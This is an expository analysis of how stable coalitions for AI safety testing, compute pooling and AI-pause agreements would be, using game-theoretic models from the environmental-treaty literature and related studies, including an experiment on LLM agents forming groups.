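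*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies a pool of data that only contributors can use. Hospitals, for example, might combine records of a rare disease to estimate an average that none can measure well alone. Each participant adds random noise to its data before sharing it. More noise gives the participant more privacy but makes the joint estimate less accurate.

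A participant wants to keep its burden low, meaning its privacy cost plus the expected squared error of its estimate. An outsider has only its own data and a burden of σ², the error of a single measurement. For identical participants that each choose their own noise, the formulas of Bassily and colleagues give each of k members a burden of

σ²/k + a × k^((2α + 1)/3) × (1 + 2/k).

Here a measures how much participants care about privacy, and α describes how the risk from sharing changes as the pool grows. If α is −1, doubling the membership halves the risk, which can happen when members see only the combined result. If α is 0, the risk doesn't depend on the number of members. If α is 1, doubling the membership doubles the risk, because each added member might misuse or leak the data.

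The table uses σ² = 1 and a = 0.3. A member stays if its burden is at most 1.

| When membership doubles, the risk | Burden with 10 members | Burden with 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Stays the same | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| Doubles | 3.70 | 30.61 |

Ten identical participants can therefore stay together in the first two cases, but a hundred can do so only in the first. For very large groups, Bassily and colleagues prove that full membership is stable if α is below −1/2, meaning the risk falls faster than one over the square root of the membership. If α is above −1/2, full membership is unstable once the group is large enough.

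A pool of identical participants also has no stable size between none and all of them. With a hundred participants and an unchanging risk, a pool of 26 gives each member a burden just below 1. A 27th participant would join, because it expects a burden of 0.96 if the others don't change their noise. But with 27 members, everyone adds more noise and the burden rises just above 1, so members want to leave.

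A veto can stop this cycle. Bassily and colleagues also consider a rule under which a newcomer may enter only if nobody would then prefer to leave. Under that rule, 26 is the only stable pool size.

Members of these pools add too much noise to protect their own data, because each ignores how its noise affects the others. In one example with three members, the joint estimate has an expected squared error of 1.48, which is worse than the error of 1 that each member could get using only its own data. If a central body chose the noise to minimize the total burden, the error would be 0.89.

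A testing coalition that collected confidential reports of AI failures could face the same problem. A developer that removes too many details from its reports protects itself but makes the collection less useful. The model fits this case only loosely, because in the model all participants estimate a single average and nobody outside benefits from the result. If developers used the reports to make their public AI systems safer, outsiders would benefit too, and developers would have less reason to join.

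### Experiments with people and with language models

Karp and Simon cite three laboratory studies from 2009 that found moderate support for the theoretical prediction that few players join a coalition in the simplest version of the game.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) experimented with six language-model agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. In each episode, the agents formed groups to answer a question that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. A group's value was based on its best member in each skill, minus a coordination penalty that grew with the group's size. Members shared this value equally.

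In every round, each agent said whether it wanted to stay in its group or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. They counted an outcome as stable if no agent preferred to be elsewhere.

| How the groups formed | Stable episodes |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Agents answered directly | 41.8% |
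| Each agent joined the group with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% |
| Agents reasoned step by step | 58.4% |
| Agents reasoned several times and took the majority answer | 62.7% |
| Agents followed a prompt about skills, value and coordination costs | 73.2% |

With the last method, stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3 percent with four agents to 57.2 percent with ten. The average group had only about two members, however many agents there were. The time limit may explain part of the decline, because episodes that reached it counted as unstable, and episodes with ten agents took 28.3 rounds on average.

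The reported groups don't fit the payoffs, however. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, an agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, an agent in a pair gets at most 0.19, and larger groups do worse, so every agent should have preferred to work alone. Agents that always chose the highest payoff should have separated and stayed apart, yet the paper reports stability in only about half of the episodes with such agents.

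The researchers checked stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so the percentages show how often the agents said they were content, not whether they could have gained by moving. Because the agents got no benefit from groups they hadn't joined, the experiment cannot test whether free riding limits a coalition to three members. It also gives no evidence about how states or companies would behave, since they have budgets, voters or shareholders, and can sign contracts.

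The experiment could be more relevant if governments or companies let AI agents negotiate for them. Stability closely followed how consistently an agent answered when asked the same question again. When the researchers raised the setting that controls how random a model's answers are from 0 to 1, agreement between repeated answers fell from 86 to 51 percent, and the share of stable outcomes fell from 73.2 to 41.5 percent.

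## Which sizes are stable when the coalition can commit first

The coalitions in the previous section choose their contributions at the same time as outsiders do. Under the leadership assumption, a coalition commits its testing or computing power first, and can choose the amount based on how it expects outsiders to react.

### When moving first makes no difference

In the earlier game with ten institutes, each outsider does 1 unit of testing whatever the coalition does, so committing first changes nothing and the stable size is still three.

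In *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) works through the same game for countries that reduce pollution. Every payoff is 400 times as large as in the testing example, but the stable coalition again has three members.

The order of moves matters when outsiders do less because the coalition does more, as in the earlier variant with falling benefits. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes.

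### Barrett's model with ten institutes

Barrett (1994) studied coalitions whose members commit first in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Suppose ten institutes do Q units of testing in total. Each gains (100Q − Q²/2)/10 from the total and loses 0.125q² by doing q units itself. The next unit is worth 10 to each institute at the start, 2 once they have done 80 units in total, and nothing once they have done 100.

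If every institute acts alone, each does 8 units and gets 472. If all ten cooperate, each does about 9.8 units and gets 487.8.

Under the best-response assumption, no coalition is stable. If two institutes form a coalition, each counts the benefit to both and does 13.8 units of testing instead of 8. The eight outsiders respond by cutting their testing from 8 units each to 6.9, so the total rises only from 80 to 82.8. Each member of the pair gets about 461, less than the 472 it would get with no coalition. Larger coalitions also lose members. For example, an institute that left the full coalition would get 499 instead of 487.8.

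Under leadership, the coalition takes the outsiders' reaction into account. If a coalition of k members commits to a total of C units, each outsider does

(100 − C) / (12.5 − k).

The coalition chooses the C that gives its members the most.

| Members | Units per member | Units per outsider | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.0 | – | 472.0 | 4,720 |
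| 2 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 474.0 | 466.6 | 4,681 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 472.3 | 468.9 | 4,699 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 472.2 | 474.9 | 4,738 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 473.7 | 482.5 | 4,781 |
| 10 | 9.8 | – | 487.8 | – | 4,878 |

Four is the only stable size. A member of a coalition of four gets 472.2 and would get 468.9 if it left. An institute outside that coalition gets 474.9 and would get 473.7 if it joined as the fifth member. The coalition of four raises the total by 18 out of a possible 158, or about 11 percent.

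### How holding back keeps members in

A pair that commits first does less testing than its two members would if they acted alone. For each unit of testing it cuts, the eight outsiders together add about 0.76 units, so total testing falls by only about 0.24 units. The pair therefore saves the full cost of that unit but loses less than a quarter of its benefit.

A larger coalition has more reason to do more, because it counts the benefit to more members and fewer outsiders are left to replace what it withholds. In this example, coalitions with fewer than about 3.6 members do less per member than outsiders do, and larger ones do more.

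This makes staying outside a small coalition unattractive. If one of four members leaves, the other three cut their testing from 8.9 units each to 6.7, and the leaver still has to do 8.4 itself. It saves about 1.0 in costs but loses 4.3 in benefits. Under the best-response assumption, by contrast, a member that leaves a pair saves 15.8 in costs and loses only 5.1 in benefits.

Coalitions of two or three also leave the ten institutes worse off in total than no coalition. Each member of a pair gains 2, but each of the eight outsiders loses more than 5. When a small group of institutes announces a joint programme, governments should therefore ask how much testing it will do, because the members may do less together than they would separately.

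### Large coalitions where little is at stake

Barrett's best-known finding is that the stable coalition can have any size from two members to all of them, but it is large only when cooperation adds little. Changing the cost of testing in the same example shows why.

| Cost of q units | Total units with no coalition | Stable size | Gain from that coalition | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005q² | 99 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
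| 0.025q² | 95 | 8 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.125q² | 80 | 4 | 18 | 158 |
| 0.5q² | 50 | 3 | 205 | 920 |

When testing is very cheap, institutes acting alone already do 99 of the 100 useful units of testing. A coalition of all ten is stable, but it adds only 0.4 to a total of almost 5,000. When testing is expensive, cooperation could add 920, but the stable coalition has only three members and adds 205. Under the best-response assumption, no coalition is stable at any of these costs.

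Coalitions can be larger when testing is cheap because of how outsiders react. An institute that can test cheaply will quickly make up for what others leave undone, so the coalition gains more by holding back, and outsiders have more to lose when it does. The last row of the table also applies to the earlier variant in which each unit reduces the value of the next by 0.1. In that variant, a pair broke up when everyone moved at once, but a coalition of three is stable if it can commit first.

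Other cost and benefit curves give different stable sizes. In one version that Barrett tested, each additional unit brings less benefit but costs the same, and no coalition forms. He concluded that when there are many countries, an agreement of this kind can improve little on what they would do without it, and he considered this result robust. With many countries, one departure reduces the other members' benefits only slightly, so they have no reason to cut back by much, and the country that leaves loses little.

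Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, proved part of this more generally. If efforts are substitutes and outsiders' reactions follow a straight line, the stable coalition under leadership is at least as large as under best response. Barrett had shown this only with numerical examples. Finus and colleagues then simulated 100 identical countries, with a lower cost of cutting emissions in each successive row of the table. The table gives gains as percentages of what the countries would get without cooperating.

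| Stable size, best response | Stable size, leadership | Possible gain | Gain under leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 135.57% | 1.89% |
| None | 3 | 49.76% | 1.02% |
| None | 9 | 0.98% | 0.01% |
| None | 22 | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| None | 46 | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| None | 100 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Committing first changes membership most in the bottom rows, where it hardly affects the outcome. In the top row, it adds one member and more than doubles the gain, from 0.79 to 1.89 percent, but this is still a small part of what the countries could achieve.

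Automated safety tests could produce the same pattern. If a test costs almost nothing to run, dozens of institutes might join a coalition to run it, but each would probably have run it without the coalition. A large membership would then be weak evidence that the coalition had changed anything.

### The dispute over negative emissions

In his calculations, Barrett let countries choose how much pollution to remove without checking that they had that much to remove, so some of his large coalitions required members to have negative emissions. Later researchers disagreed about how to fix this flaw.

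The second row of the cost table has this problem if the units stand for pollution. Suppose ten countries each emit 10 units, for a total of 100. Each of the eight members would want to cut 10.5 units, half a unit more than it emits.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, considered only cases in which emissions stay above zero. With more than four countries, they found that exactly one coalition size is stable, and it is always two, three or four. Members of the stable coalition get almost the lowest payoff that members could get in a coalition of any size. In the ten-institute example, too, members get 472.2 in the stable coalition of four and more in a coalition of any other size.

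Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, argued that excluding cases was the wrong way to handle negative emissions. They kept these cases but set a country's emissions to zero whenever they would otherwise be negative. With this correction, they recovered Barrett's main results, including the large coalitions.

Their approach works in the example. If no country can cut more than 10 units, each of the eight members cuts exactly 10 and gets 496.7. A member would get slightly less by leaving (496.6), so all eight stay. An outsider gets 497.6 and would get 496.9 by joining, so none joins.

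The two results are compatible because they cover different cases. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza explain in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first* that the limit of four members applies when every country still emits something, while larger coalitions can be stable once emissions reach zero.

Diamantoudi and colleagues also separate the decision about how much to produce from the decision about how much of the resulting pollution to clean up, which earlier work had combined. As cleaning up gets cheaper, outsiders react more strongly to the coalition and larger coalitions become stable, but countries acting alone would then clean up almost as much. If cleaning up is expensive, a large coalition is possible only when the damage is high relative to the benefits of production, and it would require negative net emissions. They think climate change now involves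 both high damage and high clean-up costs, so moving first will not be enough.

For AI, this dispute matters mainly for agreements that restrict something. A company that promises to limit its large training runs cannot cut them below zero. Members of a coalition that asks for deep cuts may reach that limit, in which case Rubio and Ulph's treatment is the relevant one. An agreement to share testing has no such limit, though testers cannot find more flaws than a model has.

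### What trade adds

Outsiders also react through prices. If a coalition burns less oil, oil becomes cheaper and other countries burn more. In *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, Eichner and Pethig (2013) added markets for fuel and consumer goods to the leadership model. Five of ten countries formed a stable coalition in one example, and 43 of 100 in another. Emissions stayed above zero in both, so these coalitions do not depend on the flaw in Barrett's calculations. Without trade, the stable coalitions were smaller.

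They achieved very little, however. By Eichner and Pethig's formulas, the coalition of five lowers total emissions by about 0.02 percent, while full cooperation among the ten would lower them by 8 percent. The reason is the same as in the testing example. Members of a coalition of about 4.9 countries would emit exactly as much as they would without a coalition, and the stable size, five, is the next whole number. Eichner and Pethig suggest calling smaller coalitions "anti-climate coalitions" because they increase their emissions and leave the other countries to cut back.

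These are numerical examples with identical countries, and Eichner and Pethig could not prove that the pattern always holds. But a similar reaction could plausibly occur in the market for AI chips. If several governments agreed to buy fewer chips to slow AI development, the price might fall and outsiders might buy more. A manufacturer with a long waiting list could sell the chips to the next customer.

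### When one party's effort encourages another's

The results change if outsiders do more when the coalition does more. Finus and colleagues show how this can happen when countries have a second way to protect themselves. In their climate model, a country can cut emissions, which helps everyone, or build defences such as sea walls, which help only the country that builds them.

A hospital that uses AI has a similar choice between relying on shared safety tests and keeping its AI systems isolated from patient records. As shared testing improves, the hospital may relax the isolation, and it then depends more on the tests. Suppose each unit of shared testing directly lowers the value of the next by 0.02, but the weaker isolation raises it by 0.03. The next unit is then worth 0.01 more than the last, so the hospital has a reason to contribute more testing as others do.

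A coalition that commits first does more than it otherwise would, to encourage outsiders. At any given size short of full membership, everyone gains from this, but outsiders gain more than members because they bear less of the additional cost. Committing first can therefore make staying outside more tempting.

Suppose ten institutes have the original costs of q²/2, the first unit of testing is worth 1 to each institute, and every unit raises the value of the next by 0.00955. If all ten cooperate, each gets 1,111. Under the best-response assumption, a member that left would get 1,050, so the full coalition is stable. Under leadership, the other nine would do 43 units each instead of 41 to encourage the leaver to test more. The leaver would then get 1,130, so the full coalition breaks up, and the only stable size is three.

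This reversal occurs in a very narrow range, since the full coalition holds under neither assumption at 0.0095 and under both at 0.0096. Finus and colleagues found the same pattern in their version with at least seven countries. There, a coalition of three is always stable. Full membership is sometimes stable too, but under leadership it requires a stronger reaction from outsiders. They could not prove that leadership never leads to a larger coalition in other versions.

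The example leaves out what each institute gains from protecting itself. When Finus and colleagues included that, the possible gain from cooperation was at most 0.01 percent in simulations where all 100 countries stayed together, except in a version where shared effort makes private protection more useful instead of less. In that version, full cooperation was both stable and very valuable. They considered such a relationship unlikely, and in a wide search of the climate literature they found only one study that claimed it, for flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and the Ganges.

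It is not known whether AI testing by one institute discourages or encourages testing by others, and the answer may differ by task. If two institutes could run the same cyber test, one running it probably makes the other less likely to. A coalition that publishes its testing software may encourage others to test, because it makes their tests cheaper. According to Finus and colleagues, studies of environmental rules have found that both technology and political pressure spread from one country to its neighbours, although not all of those studies were about climate change.

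### Could an AI coalition commit in this way?

To lead, a coalition has to let outsiders see its decision before they make theirs and convince them that it won't change its mind. The second condition is hard to meet because, in Barrett's model, the coalition has to commit to doing less than it will later want to do.

The stable coalition of four promises 8.9 units of testing per member, and each of the six outsiders responds with 7.6. Once the outsiders have chosen, the members would do best to raise their own testing to 11.8 units each, which would increase each member's payoff from 472.2 to 479.9. Outsiders who foresee this will test less from the start, and the coalition will lose its advantage.

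Building a data centre shows that a coalition will probably use at least that much computing power, because most of the money is already spent. It does not solve this problem, though, because the members can always build another. It is better suited to cases where one party's effort encourages others to do more, because a leader then wants to prove that it will do a lot. The data centre also matters to outsiders only if they benefit from what it produces, for example because the pool publishes its models instead of keeping them for paying members.

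A fixed budget comes closer to what Barrett's model requires. If several parliaments have approved spending for five years, a testing coalition cannot easily double its staff in the second year. Outsiders can read the budget and plan around it, but they would still have to estimate how much testing the money will buy, which depends on salaries, automation and how much access developers allow.

Outsiders can easily see a published testing plan, but the coalition can easily change it. A coalition might announce that it will test for cyber risks and leave fraud to others. Outsiders have more reason to believe this if the coalition has no fraud specialists than if it has an idle team of them. The plan would also be harder to reverse if other institutes had already hired people based on it, since their governments would complain.

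The speed of AI development weakens all these commitments. A plan to run 100 tests may be sensible in January but inadequate by June, after a new model proves able to do things that nobody had planned to test. Few governments would then keep a promise to run only 100. Compute budgets become outdated just as quickly because the cost of a leading cluster keeps rising, so outsiders could reasonably expect the members to revise the original budget.

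Short commitments are more believable than long ones. A coalition could fix its programme for the next model release or the next six months. That would give other institutes enough time to divide up the remaining work, but would be too short for the technology to change completely. The coalition would commit first in each round, and outsiders would see after each one whether it had kept its word.

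A public safety institute would also find it hard to defend deliberately doing less testing. In the model, outsiders reliably do most of the testing that the coalition leaves undone, but real institutes may lack the staff or may not notice the gap until someone has exploited a flaw. If the coalition held back and was wrong about the outsiders, it would make AI less safe for its own members too. Best response is therefore probably a better starting assumption for testing coalitions than leadership, which should be reserved for coalitions whose budgets are fixed and whose outsiders have shown that they can take over the work.

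## Entry rules, thresholds, penalties and payments that hold larger coalitions together

In the main examples with ten testing institutes, stable coalitions have only three or four members and achieve about a tenth of what full cooperation could, whether or not the coalition moves first. Members can try to do better by changing the terms of the agreement. They can require a minimum number of members, pay reluctant members, reserve benefits for members and penalise outsiders, or make promises that others can check.

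### A minimum number of members

Under a minimum-participation rule, an agreement takes effect only once a set number of parties have joined, and it lapses if membership later falls below that number. Without this rule, a member that leaves the full coalition in the ten-institute testing game gets 81.5 instead of 50. If the rule requires all ten members, one departure ends the coalition and the leaver gets 9.5, which is 40.5 less than it would get by staying.

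For any threshold from three to ten, the stable coalition size is the threshold itself. If the rule requires six members, for example, six institutes join and four stay out, because a seventh would get 27.5 by joining and 39.5 by staying out.

| Members required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 12% |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 48% |
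| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 50 | – | 100% |

However, the members may not carry out the threat to dissolve. If one of the ten leaves, the other nine get 9.5 each by dissolving the coalition and 41.5 each by continuing it. A member that expects the others to follow their own interests will leave, and the remaining nine will then rewrite the rule.

Members don't need threats to enforce a minimum size when the project physically requires it. In the earlier compute-pool example, a joint model needs the capacity of eight members, so seven cannot build it even if they want to. Testing coalitions rarely have such a minimum. They could imitate one by making each government's funding legally conditional on everyone else's, so that if one member left, the remaining nine would each have to return to their parliaments before continuing.

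People sometimes carry out this kind of threat even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment with groups of four. Each player first chose whether to join a body that would make its members contribute to a common fund. The body formed only if everyone who had joined then voted for it. Players often voted against it when someone had stayed out, even where those who had joined would have earned more with it, and most of the bodies that formed included all four players. The players chose their own threshold by voting, so this is only indirect evidence about thresholds fixed in advance. A government would also find it harder than a laboratory player to justify closing a useful testing programme because one country had left.

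Requiring everyone to join also means that one failed vote can block the agreement. If each of ten parliaments has an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, all ten do so only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to nine raises the chance of success to 91 percent if all ten try to ratify, but it also lets one institute stay out on purpose. That institute gets about 55 on average by staying out, compared with about 45 by joining. The agreement then needs all nine of the others, and the chance that they all ratify is 63 percent, barely above the original 60 percent.

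### Payments to reluctant members

Payments cannot enlarge a coalition of identical institutes, because whatever one member receives, another has to give up. Each member of the full coalition could get 81.5 by leaving, so keeping all ten would take 815 in total, and they have only 500.

Payments can help when members have different stakes. In the earlier variant, one large institute values testing five times as much as each of nine small ones, and the small ones always gain by leaving a coalition that includes the large one. The table shows what changes if the large institute can pay the small ones to stay.

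| Small members | Total for the coalition | Total needed so that nobody gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 71 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 106.5 |
| 3 | 176 | 170 |
| 4 | 247.5 | 267.5 |

The large institute can pay three small ones to stay in the coalition. Each small institute gets 6 before any payment and would get 27.5 by leaving, so it needs a payment of at least 21.5 to stay. The large institute pays 64.5 in all and keeps 93.5, more than the 87.5 it would get by leaving. This coalition of four achieves 28 percent of the possible gain.

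To set the payments, the large institute has to know how much the others value testing, but each of them has a reason to understate this. The large institute may therefore pay for tests that the others would have run anyway.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models payments together with a cost of leaving. In its example, pollution harms three of four countries. The fourth is unharmed, so it loses by cutting its emissions. Countries join or leave one at a time, whenever doing so benefits them immediately. Without a cost of leaving, the process always ends with two of the three harmed countries in a coalition and the other two countries outside.

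The researchers then add a penalty for leaving, either a fee or a damaged reputation. The fourth country gets 3.076 in the full coalition and 4.500 outside it, so a penalty of 1.424 is enough to keep it in. The others would gain less by leaving, so the same penalty can keep all four together.

But a cost of leaving doesn't bring anyone in, because once two harmed countries have formed a pair, the third does better outside. The model reaches full membership only if the fourth country starts the agreement and the others then join, which happens about 19 percent of the time. The other 81 percent of cases end with a pair. The 19 percent figure also depends on the model's convention of counting everything a country earns alone as its gain from going first.

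Grabisch and colleagues propose paying each country what it added to the coalition's value when it joined. Unlike the Shapley value, which counts every order of joining, their rule counts only the orders that the process can produce. Averaged over the routes to full membership, the fourth country gets 4.500, exactly what it could get outside, and the other three give up about 0.47 each. These payments make the agreement fairer to the fourth country but don't add members, because countries in the model ignore them when deciding whether to join or leave.

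If countries did take payments into account, the cost of leaving would need to be only about a fifth as large as without payments. The four countries produce 27.8 together, but the amounts each could get by leaving on its own add up to about 29.0, so no division of the 27.8 would give every country enough to stay. A leaving cost of about 0.3 for each country would make up the difference, provided the others compensated the fourth.

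A coalition cannot easily make a sovereign state pay for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues note that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement. Members of a compute pool could pay a deposit when they join and lose it if they leave, so the pool would not have to collect a fee from a government after it has left. But a large deposit may deter the reluctant states that the pool most needs to attract.

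### Benefits for members and penalties on outsiders

A coalition can also make it less attractive to stay outside. In the ten-institute game, all ten stay together if no more than about 61 percent of the value of members' testing reaches outsiders. Penalties can have the same effect. Suppose every member imposes a loss of t on each outsider, for example by refusing to trade with it. A member that leaves a coalition of k gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 as before, but now loses t(k − 1) in penalties. It therefore stays if

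k ≤ 3 + 2t.

A penalty of 1 per member holds five institutes together, and a penalty of 3.5 holds all ten.

Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides. Suppose an outsider loses 4 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and each member loses 2 for each outsider it refuses to trade with.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
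| 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 45.5 |

The minimum viable coalition in this example has five members. Once it has at least five, outsiders gain by joining, and the coalition grows to ten. Below five, members gain by leaving, and each departure leaves the rest with one more outsider to penalise and one fewer partner to share the work. A single member that leaves a coalition of ten therefore soon has a reason to return, but if six leave together, the other four leave too.

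Starting such a coalition is hard. Five founders get 7.5 each, less than the 9.5 each would get with no coalition, so they need to expect a sixth member to join, which would raise their payoff to 14 each.

A proposed agreement among middle powers would use penalties to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, without waiting for a superpower to join. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of non-members' AI services. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, members would respond in stages, from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Members would all act at once, which would spread any retaliation across the group.

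The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This would spare the first signatories the cost of imposing penalties while they were too few to influence anyone, the problem the five founders face in the example. The population condition would also prevent a small group of rich countries from starting the agreement alone. The agreement would rely on its trade restrictions to keep members in afterwards, since the threshold only determines when it starts.

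The plan assumes that each new member makes staying outside more damaging, until a superpower could weaken its rivals by joining. That depends on who the members are. A group with a fifth of the world's GDP but none of the scarce inputs to chipmaking could refuse to buy a superpower's AI services, but it could not cut off its supply of chips. Timing matters too, because a government that thought superintelligence was close and would bring lasting dominance might accept several years of isolation to get it. The plan's designers concede this and expect that a late start would require more extreme measures.

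Reserving benefits for members creates a different problem when the members compete with each other. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies banks that pool what they know about money laundering. Every bank benefits from a warning, but the bank that gives it may have to pay for an investigation and may reveal to competitors how it detects suspicious payments. Each bank therefore has a reason to understate its suspicions while using everyone else's. In the simulations, compulsory sharing achieves 56 percent of the best possible welfare, barely more than the 54 percent achieved without sharing.

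The proposed remedy rewards each bank for the accuracy of its reports. One possible rule pays 1 minus the squared error. If a bank thinks a payment is 30 percent likely to be illegal and reports 30 percent, it earns 0.79 on average. If it reports only 10 percent, it earns 0.75. With such rewards, sharing achieves 87 percent of the best possible welfare.

Larger groups make honest reporting easier in this model because a bank's costs depend on the group's combined estimate of the risk, and one report affects that estimate less when there are more banks. Ni and colleagues also find that a bank's value to the group depends on how much business it does with the other members, not on its size, and they offer this as a criterion for admission. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that hosts several developers' models might add more to a pool of AI incident reports than a larger developer that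 works alone.

The simulations use artificial data, and the rewards depend on someone eventually finding out which warnings were right. Investigators can often tell whether a payment was illegal, but it is harder to tell whether an AI system that behaved strangely in a test would have caused harm.

### Promises that others can check

A membership commitment alone would stop members from leaving but not from cheating, which can benefit them even more. If one of the ten institutes stays but secretly does 1 unit of testing while the others do 10 each, it gets 90.5, more than it would get by leaving. The coalition therefore also needs a way to check how much testing each member does.

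*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents an early model of voluntary safety promises. Two developers race for a large prize, and each can either take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them. They can promise each other to take precautions, but the promise counts only if both make it. A developer that breaks its promise is slowed down as a penalty. A developer that never promised faces no penalty, but a rival that was willing to promise will then usually skip precautions too.

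One simulation modeled 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, its own interest conflicts with the common interest when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. In much of this range, penalizing only developers who broke a promise to take precautions led to fewer unsafe choices than penalizing every unsafe developer. At lower risks, developers who had promised nothing could still move fast, which produced the larger total benefit in the model. That total counts only the developers' own gains and losses, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. When penalties were weak, some developers made promises and broke them.

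Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on tamper-resistant AI chips, ask when a verified agreement between two blocs would hold. The chips would contain a processor that could prove what they had been used for. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. If one bloc breaks it, both race, and winning is worth W. The agreement holds if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1,

where c is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the bloc that cheated first wins. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74 percent. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Fast detection helps because it keeps p close to 50 percent.

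Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that pause capability research but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme needs less and less time to succeed. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect violations as the pause continues, and faster detection costs more.

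In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both show restraint, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 in an open race. A cheating country that inspectors catch in time also gets 1, so a 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating no better than complying. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with an open race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

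| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research at the same level in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |

Matching safety research makes restraint safer. In the simulation of a 36-month pause, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the assumed 10 percent risk under cooperation, lowering it to 6.8 percent. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and will pay for more monitoring.

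These months come from a model with illustrative payoffs and costs and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the main example, it cannot hold at all if the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader, because the trailing country could then catch up in 4.4 months. Even when restraint could hold, an open race remains a possible outcome. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would still fail to catch 68 percent of attempts in time.

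### From two parties to many

A party that breaks a two-party agreement ends it, and so can't keep benefiting from it. When one of ten parties breaks an agreement, the other nine may continue, as they would if nobody enforced a minimum-participation rule. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them, and several parts of the two-country model depend on this.

A coalition's response to cheating may depend on its size. If one of two countries cheats, the other restarts its own programme because nobody else will act. In a larger group, each member may wait for another to take on the burden of punishing the cheat. Han and colleagues' model includes developers who keep their promises but leave punishment to others. They expect a race among many developers to follow the same general pattern as a race between two, but they leave promises among more than two developers for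 future work.

Monitoring also costs more in a larger coalition. Suppose a third country joins the agreement in Gan's main example, each country has to monitor the other two separately, and the gain from cooperation stays the same. This is equivalent to doubling the cost of monitoring, and the agreement can never hold. A shared inspectorate could avoid the duplication, but all three countries would have to trust it. Each additional member is also another potential cheat and another potential source of leaks.

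A large group may also be slow to update its rules. Besides chips that prove what they have done, Aarne and Petrie consider chips that enforce rules directly and need new rules every few months. If several major states must all sign each update, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. If they fail to agree before the old rules expire, every chip could shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules until the states agree. They would also let smaller states sign as one bloc, so that those states have a say but not a veto each.

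### Members that ask what happens after they leave

In the ten-institute game, a coalition of eight can hold together if its members are farsighted, meaning that each considers whether others would follow it out. Grabisch and colleagues use a simpler test of farsightedness, in which a country follows a route to an agreement only if the final division gives it at least what it could get alone. In their four-country example, the payments on the routes to full membership meet this test for every country.

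A stricter test is whether any member could do better by leaving. In a game with five institutes and the same costs and benefits as the ten-institute game, all five can stay in the coalition if they are farsighted.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – |

If one of the five members leaves and the other four stay together, it gets 16.5 instead of 12.5. But a coalition of four is unstable, because another member can raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving too. The remaining three have no reason to leave. The first leaver therefore ends up with 10.5, less than the 12.5 it would get by staying in the coalition of five, so it stays if it foresees this.

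This depends on how soon a second member leaves. The first leaver gains 4 a year until then and loses 2 a year afterwards. If the second departure takes two years, leaving benefits any government that looks less than six years ahead, which includes most governments facing an election. The second departure may well come sooner, because the last three members get only 6.5 each and no member wants to be one of them.

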